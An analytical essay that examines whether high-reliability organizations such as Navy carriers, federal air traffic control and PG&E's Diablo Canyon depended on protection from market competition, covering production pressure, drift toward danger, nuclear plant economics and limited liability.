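# Insulation from market competition as a precondition of organizational high reliability

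## What is a high-reliability organization, and what would insulate one from competition?

A high-reliability organization (HRO) is one that runs a hazardous technology at full demand for long periods with almost no serious failures. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing the idea in the mid-1980s from studies of Navy aircraft carriers, the US air traffic control system and the power operations of Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility. Hospitals and industrial firms have tried to copy such organizations ever since.

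The carrier crews and the air traffic controllers worked for the government. Pacific Gas and Electric was a regulated monopoly, the only supplier in its area, with prices set by a public authority. None of them had much reason to fear losing customers to a cheaper rival, which raises the question of how far their safety depended on that protection. Insulation here means any arrangement that keeps an organization from losing money, funding or position when it chooses safety over output. If high reliability requires insulation, advice about culture and training will do little for a firm in a crowded market. The question matters to airlines, investor-owned hospitals and the companies that build the most capable AI models.

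### Why serious accidents seemed inevitable

The Berkeley researchers were answering the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay that discusses Perrow alongside more hopeful safety theorists, quotes his book's conclusion that "the system caused the accident, not the operators."

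Perrow's normal accident theory concerns technologies with two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that separate small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that a process, once started, has to finish within a certain period, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety. In a system with both properties, a stuck valve and a misleading gauge can produce a situation the operators have never seen, and the process keeps running while they try to make sense of it. Perrow argued that some combination of failures would eventually cause an accident. He called such accidents normal because the potential for them lies in the design, however rarely they happen. On this view, extra safety devices don't remove the problem, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

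The core of the Berkeley group was Todd La Porte, a political scientist; Gene Rochlin, who had trained as a physicist; and Karlene Roberts, who studied behavior in organizations. They took Perrow seriously. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, recounts that their reading of the literature led them to conclude that such organizations were bound to fail, and that some were nonetheless doing far better than expected. Most earlier research had started from disasters, but the group decided to observe organizations on ordinary days.

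Their observations were hard to reconcile with inevitable failure. A cable across the deck catches each jet that lands on a carrier, and crews must first set four separate engines for that aircraft's weight and speed. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, calculated that crews on the carrier *Enterprise* had made about a million such settings in 250,000 landings without a recorded setting error that cost an aircraft. If the settings are independent, this record puts the true rate of disastrous errors below about three in a million, with 95 percent confidence. The definition specifies long periods because a short clean record would provide almost no evidence of reliability.

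This probably doesn't refute Perrow. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes both camps. Perrow placed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. Mining, which sits fairly low on Perrow's chart, has been very dangerous. But the Berkeley cases were weaker counterexamples than they looked, because several were loosely coupled by design. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps planes far enough apart that a controller's mistake can usually be corrected before anyone is in danger.

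That last criticism matters most for insulation. If Leveson and colleagues are right, designers can often loosen a dangerous system, but doing so reduces its output. Wide spacing between aircraft, for example, means fewer flights an hour, and somebody has to be willing and able to accept that loss.

### What counts as high reliability

The term "high-reliability organization" has been hard to define from the start. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, reports frequent complaints that writers in the field do not agree on a definition, and so uses six criteria that Rochlin drew up in 1993. Roughly, society lets the organization operate only if it stays reliable, and also expects full service from it. It cannot easily trade safety against capacity at the margin. It cannot learn its main task by trial and error, because the first error may leave no chance to try again. It has to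 manage events as they happen, including ones it could not have specified in advance. A lapse in either service or safety brings criticism almost at once.

A firm that trims its maintenance budget whenever a rival cuts prices fails the criterion about trading safety at the margin, whatever its accident record. If the criterion is applied strictly, almost no competitive firm could qualify, which would make insulation necessary by definition. A fair test has to use the record: how hazardous the work was, how much of it the organization did, for how long, and what went wrong.

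An HRO in the Berkeley sense has to meet demand for its output as well as avoid harm. A chemical plant that is never built is perfectly safe, as Leveson and colleagues point out, but it meets no demand. A plant that does run may produce its output consistently while poisoning its neighbors, and engineers would call that plant reliable but unsafe.

Karl Weick, an organizational theorist who joined the Berkeley researchers early on, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe to summarize the findings as five habits: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations (close attention to the front line), commitment to resilience, and deference to expertise over rank. Hospitals now adopt these principles under the HRO name, and *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of studies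 of such programs. According to *High-Reliability Health Care*, the habits in practice mean that workers look for small problems and report them while they are still easy to fix. This takes staff time, because somebody has to look, write the report and act on it.

### Why slack and redundancy look like waste

Slack is staff, time, money or capacity beyond what normal output requires, available when something goes wrong. Redundancy means duplicating people, checks or equipment so that one failure does not cause an accident.

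A pharmacy might keep two pharmacists on duty when one could handle the usual queue. The spare hours are slack, so nobody has to rush when there are unusually many prescriptions or a colleague is sick. The pharmacy also has redundancy if the second pharmacist checks every bottle the first one fills. If each overlooks one wrong label in a hundred, and their lapses are unrelated, only one wrong label in ten thousand gets past both.

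Suppose the second post costs $120,000 a year and prevents one error every 25 years that would do $5 million of harm. It then prevents an average of $200,000 of harm a year, so it is well worth having. But the accounts include the salary every month and never include the prevented error. A manager who cuts the post and moves on after three years is certain to show the saving, and has only about a 12 percent chance of seeing the error happen before leaving. The manager doesn't have to be reckless to do this, and can sincerely believe that the second pharmacist was doing nothing.

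Rochlin and colleagues saw the same danger on a much larger scale. They distinguished duplication, where two units do the same job, from overlap, where two units share some of their functions, and wrote that both are threatened by management models that remove them in the name of efficiency. One form of backup they described requires every unit to run below capacity so that the others can take over its work if it fails, which a cost accountant would see as underuse across the whole organization.

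The accountant is sometimes right. The arithmetic of the two pharmacists works only if their mistakes are independent, and a tired second checker who trusts the first adds little. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a backup for the rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. The failure of the primary ring led to the failure of the backup, and Leveson and colleagues add that confidence in the backup had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather. They rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe, well behind removing the hazard. So insulation from competition can at best give an organization the money for safety measures, and it doesn't ensure that the organization spends the money well.

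### Four sources of production pressure

Production pressure is pressure to deliver more, sooner or cheaper. Much of it comes from the market, though people often write as if all of it did. It has at least four sources, and an organization can be free of one but badly exposed to another.

Competition comes most obviously from rivals for customers. In 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant had lost money three years in a row and faced stiff competition from cheaper products, according to *On the Edge* (Marcus and Nichols, 1999).

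Investors are a separate source, because a company with no rivals at all can still owe them a return. Three Mile Island belonged to electric utilities with captive customers. Marcus and Nichols nevertheless list poor earnings in the background of that accident: costs were rising, and the utility had not won enough "rate relief", meaning permission to charge customers more. Protection from rivals had left it dependent on a public authority's view of what electricity should cost. (The comparison covers accidents only, so it cannot tell us how many equally short-of-money plants ran without trouble.)

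Public bodies have no customers to lose or shareholders to please, but they still face budget pressure. Rochlin and colleagues followed one aircraft carrier whose training period before deployment the Navy had shortened by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish its training during a demanding ocean exercise, and did so at visibly higher risk to people and equipment.

A mission's deadline can also create the pressure that might otherwise come from a competitor. Before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA gave its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down, second by second, to the date for completing the International Space Station. Leveson and colleagues cite it as a message about priorities that no official statement on safety could counteract. NASA was under this pressure even though no competitor was about to take the space station away from it.

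These exposures also change over time. In peacetime, when the Berkeley group went aboard, a carrier can call off flying in bad weather with little consequence. In a war, the same crew has to weigh safety against the needs of the battle. The carrier is still just as protected from the market, which suggests that calling an organization "insulated" is a poor description unless one specifies what it is insulated from and when.

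### Three versions of the claim

The idea that high reliability depends on insulation from the market can mean quite different things:

1. Insulation is necessary. No organization stays highly reliable for long while rivals or investors can punish it for being careful.
2. Insulation helps, but other arrangements can replace it.
3. The pattern only reflects which organizations researchers chose to study.

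The claim that insulation is necessary is the boldest and the easiest to refute. A single well-documented organization would refute it by safely managing a comparable hazard at full demand for decades while losing money or customers whenever it chose caution. Commercial airlines look like candidates, since they compete and seldom crash. Failures at NASA show that protection from the market is not enough to produce safety, but they are not evidence that it is unnecessary. A fall in reliability after protection is removed, with the technology unchanged, would support the claim. Governments have done something close to testing this. In *Networked reliability*, de Bruijne describes how they split up state-owned infrastructure monopolies in nearly all industries and opened many parts to competition.

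A legal safety requirement that binds every competitor also keeps a careful firm from losing out to a careless one. If that counts as insulation, the claim that insulation is necessary becomes almost impossible to refute, because any safe competitive industry will have some such rule. It makes more sense to define insulation as protection from rivals and investors themselves, and to treat a rule that leaves competition in place as a substitute for it.

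Evidence that regulation can replace insulation would be organizations exposed to competition that stay reliable under strong rules or inspectors and do worse without them. *Slack in the infrastructure of intensive care units*, a case study of a leading private hospital in Brazil, offers some support for this, but not proof. It predicts that poorer hospitals will come under pressure to cut slack, and notes that stricter regulation makes the cost-benefit argument less relevant because the slack becomes mandatory. The study also judges some of the existing Brazilian requirements too low. Replacement is much less promising than it sounds if such rules are usually set at what the industry can afford, or if firms comply only on paper.

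The third version starts from a problem with how researchers choose which organizations to study. Bourrier stresses that the Berkeley group picked its organizations deliberately and never meant to draw a large sample, and Roberts concedes that most work in the field still begins with organizations that researchers already think are reliable, or should be. This does limited damage to a claim of necessity, because it is reasonable to begin by asking what successes share, provided they are a fair sample. But three is a very small sample. Even if only half of all highly reliable organizations were insulated, three picked at random would all be insulated one time in eight.

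According to Leveson and colleagues, the original organizations also shared stable technology, nearly complete technical knowledge and missions in which safety was either the purpose or close to it. Any of these might explain their good records without a protected budget. To separate these explanations, researchers can follow the same organization through a change of owner or market and compare it with similar organizations that did not change. A reactor keeps its design when its owner starts selling power in a competitive market, and a hospital keeps much the same equipment when an investment fund buys it. If safety worsens after the change but holds steady in the comparison group, the choice of the original cases cannot explain the difference.

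## How protected were the organizations first studied?

In their 1991 article *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini reported that resources at the Berkeley sites had been abundant "until recently" and that short-term efficiency had come second to reliability. The organizations therefore formed their habits while they had plenty of money, and had rather less by the time the researchers were writing. The size of the decline, and who felt it, varied greatly between sites.

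### Federal air traffic control

Air traffic control became a nationwide government service in 1936, and general taxes paid for most of it. La Porte (1988), in *The United States Air Traffic System*, describes a system with "essentially no competitors". An airline that disliked how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handled its planes could not switch to another provider. Up to 1980, where La Porte's history ends, Congress never gave the agency less than it requested for controlling traffic.

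Self-interest probably had a lot to do with this. Members of Congress vote on the FAA's budget, and they fly constantly between Washington and their home states, so they could die if the agency fails. Very few organizations are funded by people who face that risk. The modernization of navigation equipment sped up sharply after a crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935. The FAA also ran National Airport, just across the river from the Capitol, where members could judge its work firsthand.

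Controllers handled aircraft more than 73 million times in 1980 without a mid-air collision, and the yearly total reached 75 million in 1986. The airline accident rate fell from 4.2 per 100,000 flying hours in 1940 to 0.22 in 1980, though better aircraft and instruments account for much of that drop.

La Porte reports that Congress never cut the agency's requests, but also that the agency's budget and staff fell significantly between 1950 and 1956, while air activity more than doubled. These statements can both be true if the agency, or the White House above it, asked for less. In June 1956 two airliners left their normal routes to show passengers the Grand Canyon and collided, killing 128 people. Congress investigated, and the agency took control of more high-altitude airspace, which required more controllers. La Porte describes a general pattern of congressional alarm followed by complacency.

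Resources tightened again in the 1960s. Air traffic grew while budgets and staffing stayed roughly flat, and according to La Porte, the margins for error declined. Controllers formed a union, called in sick together in 1969 and later went on strike. In 1981 the government fired 11,400 of them. The FAA's workforce fell from about 55,000 in 1980 to 47,000 in 1986, while the number of aircraft it handled rose 2 percent.

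The air traffic control system had more slack in the spacing between aircraft than in its staffing. At high altitude, controllers had to keep aircraft at least five miles apart, a rule that Rochlin and colleagues say errs broadly on the side of safety. Controllers who let planes get moderately too close three times in their careers lost their jobs. They faced no such penalty for holding a flight on the ground, because the airline and its passengers bore the delay. The FAA was under pressure to "pack the system" by keeping planes only just outside the legal minimum. But when traffic outgrew its capacity around New York, and nearly 2,000 aircraft were badly late in a single day, it could restrict the use of the airports without losing customers to a competitor.

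In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2023) compares NASA's decision to launch *Challenger* with air traffic control's response when a staffing shortage coincided with automation. Her earlier book on the controllers, *Dead Reckoning*, treats air traffic control as an organization that mostly gets things right. NASA and air traffic control were both federal agencies without commercial rivals, and both were short of resources, so protection from competitors cannot explain why their results differed.

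The lack of competitors was also partly deliberate. After the Second World War, officials consolidated training, agreed on common standards and tried to limit uncoordinated competition between civil and military controllers. La Porte thinks any technology people see as hazardous will tend to become more centralized and less competitive, because disorganization causes operational surprises. If so, monopoly and reliability are associated partly because dangerous work tends to be organized as a monopoly. Rivalry wasn't always harmful. In the 1950s the FAA and the military each insisted on their own navigation system, and the compromise combined direction-finding from one with distance measurement from the other. La Porte says this increased redundancy despite the efforts of Congress and the White House.

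### Navy carriers

Taxpayers also paid for the carriers, and the Navy faced no competitor that could land its jets at a lower price. Few organizations were probably further from the market. Yet Rochlin and colleagues judged that flight operations at sea ran closer to the limits of people and equipment than anything else they studied.

The Navy loaded each carrier with as many aircraft and spare parts as possible, since it might lose some in combat. A lighter load would have made it much less dangerous to move planes around the deck. But a fighting organization sees its ability to work near the limit as a measure of its competence, so the pressure on safety margins came from within the profession. Rochlin and colleagues also call the Navy a "can-do" organization, reluctant to admit that it isn't ready until the situation is already very dangerous.

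Staffing looked even worse, with half the officers leaving every year and almost the entire crew turning over about every forty months. The ship coped by making people's knowledge overlap. As many as a dozen people in different places might listen as the crew set the machinery that stops a landing jet, and most officers could do several jobs besides their own. This redundancy takes few extra people but a huge amount of practice, which is why the researchers described the ship as one gigantic school.

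Time at sea was therefore the carrier's most important slack, and the Navy reduced it by cutting two weeks from one ship's preparation to save money. In a note on that episode, Rochlin and colleagues mention that the *Enterprise* had recently run aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego. They suggest that a difficult exercise, which combined two that were usually separate, may have been partly to blame. The *Enterprise* was one of the two carriers the group followed through training and deployment, and the ship with the flawless record of cable settings described in the previous section.

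Taken by itself, that record holds up fairly well. A typical deployment lasted six to eight months and included 8,000 to 10,000 landings, or 30,000 to 40,000 settings. On the newer *Carl Vinson*, nobody could recall a reportable incident in the first 70,000 landings. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole fleet had made perhaps six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. The researchers used this estimate to calculate a rate of about one in a million. But the incident and error figures rely on memory, and the Navy kept no record of errors caught in time.

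Other things can go wrong besides setting the cables. A General Accounting Office audit, *Naval Aircraft Accidents During Launch and Recovery Operations* (1979), counted 730 accidents involving naval airplanes over five and a half years. Only 29, or about five a year, were associated with carrier launches and landings, and their causes included faulty valves and misaligned launch bars. The audit predates the Berkeley visits and doesn't contradict their findings. Still, anyone who describes the carriers as nearly accident-free should specify which accidents they mean, because naval flying as a whole was dangerous.

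### Pacific Gas and Electric before 1988

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) customers couldn't switch to another electricity supplier. The state set PG&E's prices by cost-of-service regulation, which lets a utility recover its approved costs, including safety costs, through customers' bills. Shareholders would not normally pay for an extra inspection or a spare crew.

California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant had cost $5.5 billion to build. The consumer division of the state's utility commission blamed shoddy work and bad management decisions, and wanted shareholders to absorb $4.4 billion, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Landmark Accord Reached on Diablo Electric Rates*. A regulated monopoly could thus be safe from rivals and still risk losing most of its investment in a plant if regulators did not approve the costs.

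The Berkeley group began with the company's electric operations and power generation departments and added Diablo Canyon later, according to Bourrier. At the time of the dispute, the company said the plant had produced 74 percent of its maximum output, against an industry average of 61 percent. That high figure measures production, and a reactor can run for much of the year either because its owner maintains it well or because its managers put off stopping it. Leveson and colleagues, who separate reliability from safety, point out that the calculated mean time between failures for plants of Chernobyl's design is 10,000 years.

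### What the 1988 settlement changed

In June 1988 PG&E, the state attorney general and the commission's consumer division settled their dispute, and the commission approved the deal that December with minor changes. Customers would pay a set price for each kilowatt-hour Diablo Canyon generated for 28 years, and this replaced the usual way of recovering most of the plant's costs. The price was 8.93 cents in 1990 and would rise to 11.89 cents in 1994. The company had to use this money to run the plant, replace equipment and meet any new federal safety requirements.

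Each of the two reactors could generate about 1,100 megawatts. At the 1990 price, shutting one down for a day cost roughly $2.4 million in revenue, while most of the plant's expenses continued. PG&E was still a monopoly, and California had not yet restructured its electricity market, but investors now lost money whenever PG&E cut output as a precaution.

The settlement gave PG&E some protection when Diablo Canyon produced little power. According to *Comments of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (1990), if output fell very low, the company could request "floor payments" as though the plant were running at 36 percent of capacity, although it might later have to refund them. These terms are less harsh than those reported in the *Los Angeles Times*, which said the plant would earn nothing when it wasn't operating. Prices also varied by season. The first 700 hours of full-power operation between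 June and September earned 130 percent of the normal price, and the first 700 hours outside those months earned 70 percent. This encouraged the company to run the plant in summer, when customers needed the power. But 700 hours is only about a month, so the company could have shut the plant for two weeks in July and still earned its full bonus.

PG&E wrote those comments because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency responsible for reactor safety, was worried about payment schemes like this one. In October 1990 the NRC issued a draft policy on economic incentives that named three potentially harmful features: sharp thresholds between reward and penalty, performance judged over short periods, and payments based on the NRC's own inspection scores. With a sharp threshold, such as a fine for falling below 60 percent of capacity, managers whose plant is at 60.1 percent in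 late December have a strong reason to put off a repair.

PG&E answered that its settlement had none of these features. It ran for 28 years, had no output target and did not depend on inspection scores. The company argued that an owner paid over decades has strong reason to maintain its plant, because a bad year can be made up later and a neglected plant will eventually stop running. It added that plants with high output had historically placed fewer demands on their safety systems. It gave no figures, and good management could easily produce both high output and fewer demands without one causing the other.

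The argument about the long run is good up to a point. Suppose a manager is deciding whether to stop a reactor for five days to inspect a suspect pump. If ignoring the pump means a 10 percent chance of a six-month breakdown, carrying on loses about 18 days of output on average, so the inspection is worthwhile. But if the inspection instead removes a one in 10,000 chance of an accident that would close both reactors for the remaining 25 years of the settlement, it saves on average less than two days of one reactor's output. On revenue alone, the manager should keep the reactor running, even though the accident might also harm many people who own no shares in the company. Incentives based on output encourage managers to prevent breakdowns that hurt production, but give them far too little reason to prevent the rare disasters that make nuclear power hazardous.

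The settlement did stop state officials from reviewing the plant's spending after the fact and refusing to let the company recover it. PG&E said it therefore did not manage the plant under the pressures of traditional utility cost standards. An engineer who wanted a new backup generator still had to persuade the company that it was worthwhile, but nobody had to worry that the commission would later call it extravagant. It is hard to judge from the company's own account whether this made up for the cost of shutdowns, and two years of operation are far too few to measure the risk of a reactor accident.

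The settlement created an Independent Safety Committee that could assess operations and make recommendations but could not issue orders. The NRC could, and it kept inspectors at the site. If Diablo Canyon stayed safe after 1988, federal inspection is a plausible reason, and the plant would then be evidence that regulation can substitute for insulation from competition. Monopoly was also not enough to keep the rest of PG&E safe, since the company's gas pipes and power lines later caused fatal disasters.

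### The people watching

La Porte argued in 1996 that high reliability depends partly on conditions outside the organization, including watchful overseers. He returned to the idea in a chapter for a NASA volume on spaceflight history, emphasizing "watchers" such as congressional committees and investigating boards.

The Berkeley sites were shielded from rivals but still faced outside pressure. Pilots' associations, passengers and members of Congress demanded safer air travel, while airlines and budget officials complained about the expense. An organization equally insulated from competition but without critics might well have become careless.

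Overseers can also accommodate budget cuts. A budget cut had shortened the carrier's training, and the final training exercise was also the test of whether the ship was ready. The crew passed, but Rochlin and colleagues report that the referees had adjusted their evaluation procedures to compensate.

### What three successes can prove

Leveson and colleagues object that the Berkeley group's studies cannot show which practices caused the good records, because the group deliberately chose successes and unsafe organizations might do the same things. The objection applies even more strongly to insulation. None of the original sites was a competitive firm, so the studies contain no comparison that could show how much protection from rivals contributed.

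Bourrier argues that the group never meant to draw a large sample, and that a few well-chosen successes are enough for studying how such work gets done at all. The researchers also declined to give recommendations. Rochlin wrote that making things work better "was not the reason for our being there". It was mostly later readers who turned the findings into advice. This seems a fair defense of the original research, but it doesn't support using the three sites as evidence that reliability requires insulation.

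Bourrier notes that the researchers never considered NASA an HRO, although it too was a public agency with no commercial rivals. NASA provides part of the missing comparison, but the studies still lack the opposite case, a highly reliable firm with rivals and demanding shareholders.

The need for access may have made it harder for researchers to find highly reliable firms in competitive markets. The Berkeley group needed years of trust and close access, and Bourrier says that negotiating entry is almost half the job in this kind of work. A company with trade secrets and nervous investors has more reason than the Navy to turn sociologists away. If this affected which organizations were studied, protected ones would be overrepresented even if competitive ones were just as safe. This is a guess, but it is at least as plausible as the idea that the group looked everywhere and found reliability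 only in organizations protected from competition.

Perrow accused the researchers of "going native", or losing their objectivity by spending so long with the people they studied. Rochlin and colleagues published their carrier findings in a Navy journal and addressed them to "our gracious host, the Navy community". But they also reported the shortened training, the higher risks and the grounding, which suggests they were still noticing problems. Perrow's complaint applies more strongly to the estimate of six or seven serious errors in twenty years, because it came from the Navy's own veterans.

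### Whether these systems were easier to run

The loose coupling that Leveson and colleagues found at the original sites helps explain why even the most junior sailor on deck could have the power to stop a landing. Stopping is almost always safe at sea because the jet can go around again in nearly empty sky. At a crowded airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of a plane taking off from a crossing runway. A junior employee can safely have this power only if the system is designed so that stopping does no harm.

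La Porte himself wrote in 1988 that air traffic control was less tightly coupled than railroads, telephone networks or electrical power, so the two sides disagree about it less than one might expect. A better reply to the critique is that the FAA and the Navy could accept the lower output that comes with loose coupling, because neither was competing to sell flights or landings. On this reading, the critique gives some support to the case for insulation, because loose coupling is something a protected organization can sustain.

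Stable technology is a harder problem for generalizing from these sites. Leveson and colleagues say that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for thirty years, largely because the agency had been unable to introduce new technology successfully and safely. They count only a few major changes in nearly 75 years of carrier aviation. Rochlin and colleagues would dispute that carrier technology was so stable. After 1946, jets, angled decks, new landing lights and radar all arrived, and crews had to learn to use them together at sea, without a manual. Both descriptions can be right, since changes may be very demanding for crews even if they come only once a decade or so.

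The slow pace of change may have depended on protection. Carrier crews still logged data from sophisticated radar with grease pencils, and they generally changed a procedure only after some unit had demonstrated an improvement in the field. The Navy could wait for that demonstration, but a company whose rival has already installed new equipment may have to adopt it before anyone knows how it fails.

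## How does competition wear safety down, and when does it help?

Companies that lack the Navy's freedom to wait rarely choose to become dangerous. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) argues that the danger usually builds gradually, as many people save a little money or effort in their ordinary work. But carelessness can also cost a company money, so competition may make some kinds of failure less common.

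### Three boundaries

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, pictured an organization's work as moving within three boundaries. One is the cost at which the organization goes bankrupt, another is the workload at which the staff can't keep up, and the third separates safe ways of working from ones that can cause an accident. Within these boundaries, people have plenty of freedom in how they do a job, and they keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules.

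Two steady pressures turn this random motion into a drift. Managers ask for lower costs, which moves the work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. People usually notice when they get near those boundaries, because the accounts show a loss or staff are exhausted. The safety boundary is much harder to see. A crew that drops a tedious valve test saves money and effort that afternoon, and the plant runs as it did before.

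Safety campaigns counter cost pressure, but Rasmussen thought they work only as long as somebody keeps them going. He also expected people to use up any extra margin that designers gave them. He preferred to show people where the boundary of safe operation is and let them learn to cope near it. That fits the aircraft carriers, whose crews worked close to the limit after long training. A 1989 World Bank workshop likewise reported that HROs had adapted to work safely close to the boundary. Such training needs slack, however, which cost pressure tends to remove.

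Rasmussen blamed Bhopal, Chernobyl and other disasters on drift toward the boundary of safe operation under pressure to cut costs in "an aggressive, competitive environment". Chernobyl is an odd example, because a Soviet state power station had no competitors. His model requires some pressure to reduce cost or effort, but that pressure can come from a budget office or a deadline as well as from a competitor. Rasmussen also offered no general way to calculate how far an organization is from the boundary, and after an accident almost any history of cost-cutting can look like drift.

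### Why people don't notice the drift

Hazardous plants usually have several defenses against the same accident, so breaching one of them has no visible effect. If three independent defenses each fail one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. If two departments each let their own defense slip to one failure in ten, all three fail together one time in 10,000. An accident is then a hundred times likelier than before, although each department believes it has raised the risk only tenfold.

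Rasmussen found a similar problem in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium. Different people handled truck loads, passenger numbers, the choice of port and the schedule. Each was trying to save money or time, and none could see how their decisions combined.

Savings also come long before accidents do, as with the pharmacy that cut its second pharmacist. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* gives the example of an Alaska Airlines jet that crashed off California in 2000, after the threads wore out on a nut that helped control its tail. The manufacturer had originally recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1985 the interval was 700 hours, and later schedule changes raised it to 1,000, 1,200 and then 1,600. From 1996 the airline greased the mechanism every eight months, or about every 2,550 hours. Checks for wear also became less frequent, and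 mechanics didn't have to record the wear they measured.

Each extension saved time that the airline could measure immediately, and each safe landing afterward made the change seem harmless. Even if a saving raises the yearly chance of an accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the company still has a 99 percent chance of avoiding one for the next ten years, and its managers may reasonably feel they can save a little more.

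Dekker attributes this sort of drift to scarcity and competition, though a single crash can't show how much competition contributed. Regulators and manufacturers also helped set maintenance standards, and airlines have presumably extended many other intervals without trouble.

Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, argues that looking further ahead reduces the apparent conflict between safety and performance, much as PG&E argued about its 28-year settlement. Taking a longer view should help when the organization itself will eventually bear the consequences of its mistakes.

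### Nuclear plants with less to spend

Marcus and Nichols looked for drift in the US nuclear industry. In data on 74 plants from 1980 to 1985, low returns on a utility's assets preceded more "significant events", the NRC's term for incidents such as unexpected reactor behavior, damage to important safety equipment and unplanned releases of radioactivity. They advise caution because the analysis used many variables for so few plants. Bad management could also have caused both the low returns and the events.

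Plants with more events also had more safety violations, and those with more major violations produced less electricity. Managers who might dismiss a violation as fussy regulation were less likely to dismiss lost output. The owners of troubled plants responded by spending more on operations and maintenance. In the late 1980s, this spending rose 77 percent at plants on the NRC's list of suspected poor performers, compared with 36 percent elsewhere. Significant events across the industry fell between 1985 and 1988, as spending grew. Drift can therefore be reversible, although in this case a regulator was applying strong pressure and most owners could ask to recover the extra cost from customers.

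Marcus and Nichols interviewed 24 managers and staff at two sites in 1992 and 1994 to see how a shortage of money affected a plant internally. The sites had the same reactor technology and had opened at about the same time. One, which they called Medallion Juncture, had an excellent safety reputation. Its staff examined every major component every five years and fixed minor leaks before each refueling shutdown, and five of its first six recruits still worked there. The other, Peninsula Haven, was among the most troubled in the country. It kept hiring consultants and replacing its managers, but seldom finished one reform before starting another.

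Both sites then had to cut costs. Medallion Juncture's managers learned that the utility was comparing their costs with those of independent power producers and might someday sell the plant. They had to trim the budget by as much as 4 percent. Engineers took on more work and doubted they could stay as alert as before, and the site began reacting to problems it would once have anticipated. The NRC sent a special team after someone acted without the required second check. Peninsula Haven cut its senior reactor operators and gave preventive maintenance a low priority. During one shutdown, equipment in a reactor was severely damaged in a way that earlier studies had warned about.

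The better plant became more like the worse one, but neither had a catastrophe. Medallion Juncture's finances had changed, but its equipment was also wearing out and its experienced staff were aging. Still, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1998) quoted a 1996 inspection by its own staff, which found that pressure to produce cheap energy had also limited the resources for fixing known problems at the Maine Yankee plant.

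These were regulated utilities, and most of the evidence concerns money in general rather than competition. Medallion Juncture comes closest to showing an effect of competition, because there the mere prospect of rivals changed how managers set the budget.

### When carelessness costs the owner money

Competition also penalizes some kinds of carelessness, because shutdowns cost the owner money, as they did at Diablo Canyon after 1988. In an example with invented figures, the owner of a reactor stopped for refueling could restart it a day early by skipping a test of the generator. The extra day of output is worth $1 million, but if the generator later fails, the reactor will be out of action for 60 days, costing the owner $60 million. The shortcut breaks even if it raises the chance of this failure by 1 in 60, so an owner who cares only about profit will refuse it if it adds more risk than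 that.

Hausman (2014) makes the same argument about real plants. A nuclear plant costs far less to run than the fossil-fuel plants it has historically competed with, so most of the revenue from another day of operation is profit.

This incentive weakens when the owner has little left to lose. An owner who plans to close the reactor permanently in 20 days can lose at most $20 million of output, and will accept an added risk of up to 1 in 20. A company with only $30 million left before bankruptcy will accept up to 1 in 30. Hausman warns that owners of plants near closure might skip some repairs. The calculation assumes that a lost day costs one day's revenue, which may be badly wrong in a race with a single prize.

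### Disasters larger than the company

Now suppose the shortcut doesn't affect breakdowns, but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost society $200 billion. The expected loss to society is $20 million, which is twenty times what the extra day is worth. But an owner whose company is worth $5 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $0.5 million. It takes the shortcut and comes out $0.5 million ahead on average. The shortcut is worthwhile for society only if the added risk is below 1 in 200,000, but the owner will accept a risk of up to 1 in 5,000.

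A $200 billion disaster is plausible. In 2016, Japan's government put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at $188 billion, according to Enerdata's *Fukushima disaster related-costs soar to US$188bn (Japan)*.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) models a firm that can spend *x* on care to reduce the probability of an accident, *p(x)*. If an accident costs *L*, society does best when the firm minimizes *x + p(x)L*. But a firm with assets *y*, smaller than *L*, can lose only *y*, so if it is risk-neutral it minimizes *x + p(x)y*. In the example, *L* is 40 times *y*, so the owner values each reduction in the chance of disaster at one-fortieth of what it is worth to society. Shavell also shows that a firm with few enough assets will take no care.

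US law limits the liability of nuclear owners further. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damage to the public exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $166 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). With the insurance, the total comes to about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether anyone paid for damage above that, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Critics call the limit a subsidy that shields the industry from the full cost of a major accident. Supporters reply that the act guarantees victims some compensation, which an ordinary lawsuit against a bankrupt utility might not.

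Insurance could restore the incentive to be careful if insurers charged dangerous plants much more. Shavell found that this depends on whether insurers can observe how careful a firm is. When they can't, as with the quality of operators' training, insurance may weaken the firm's incentive. Premiums are also small, averaging about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

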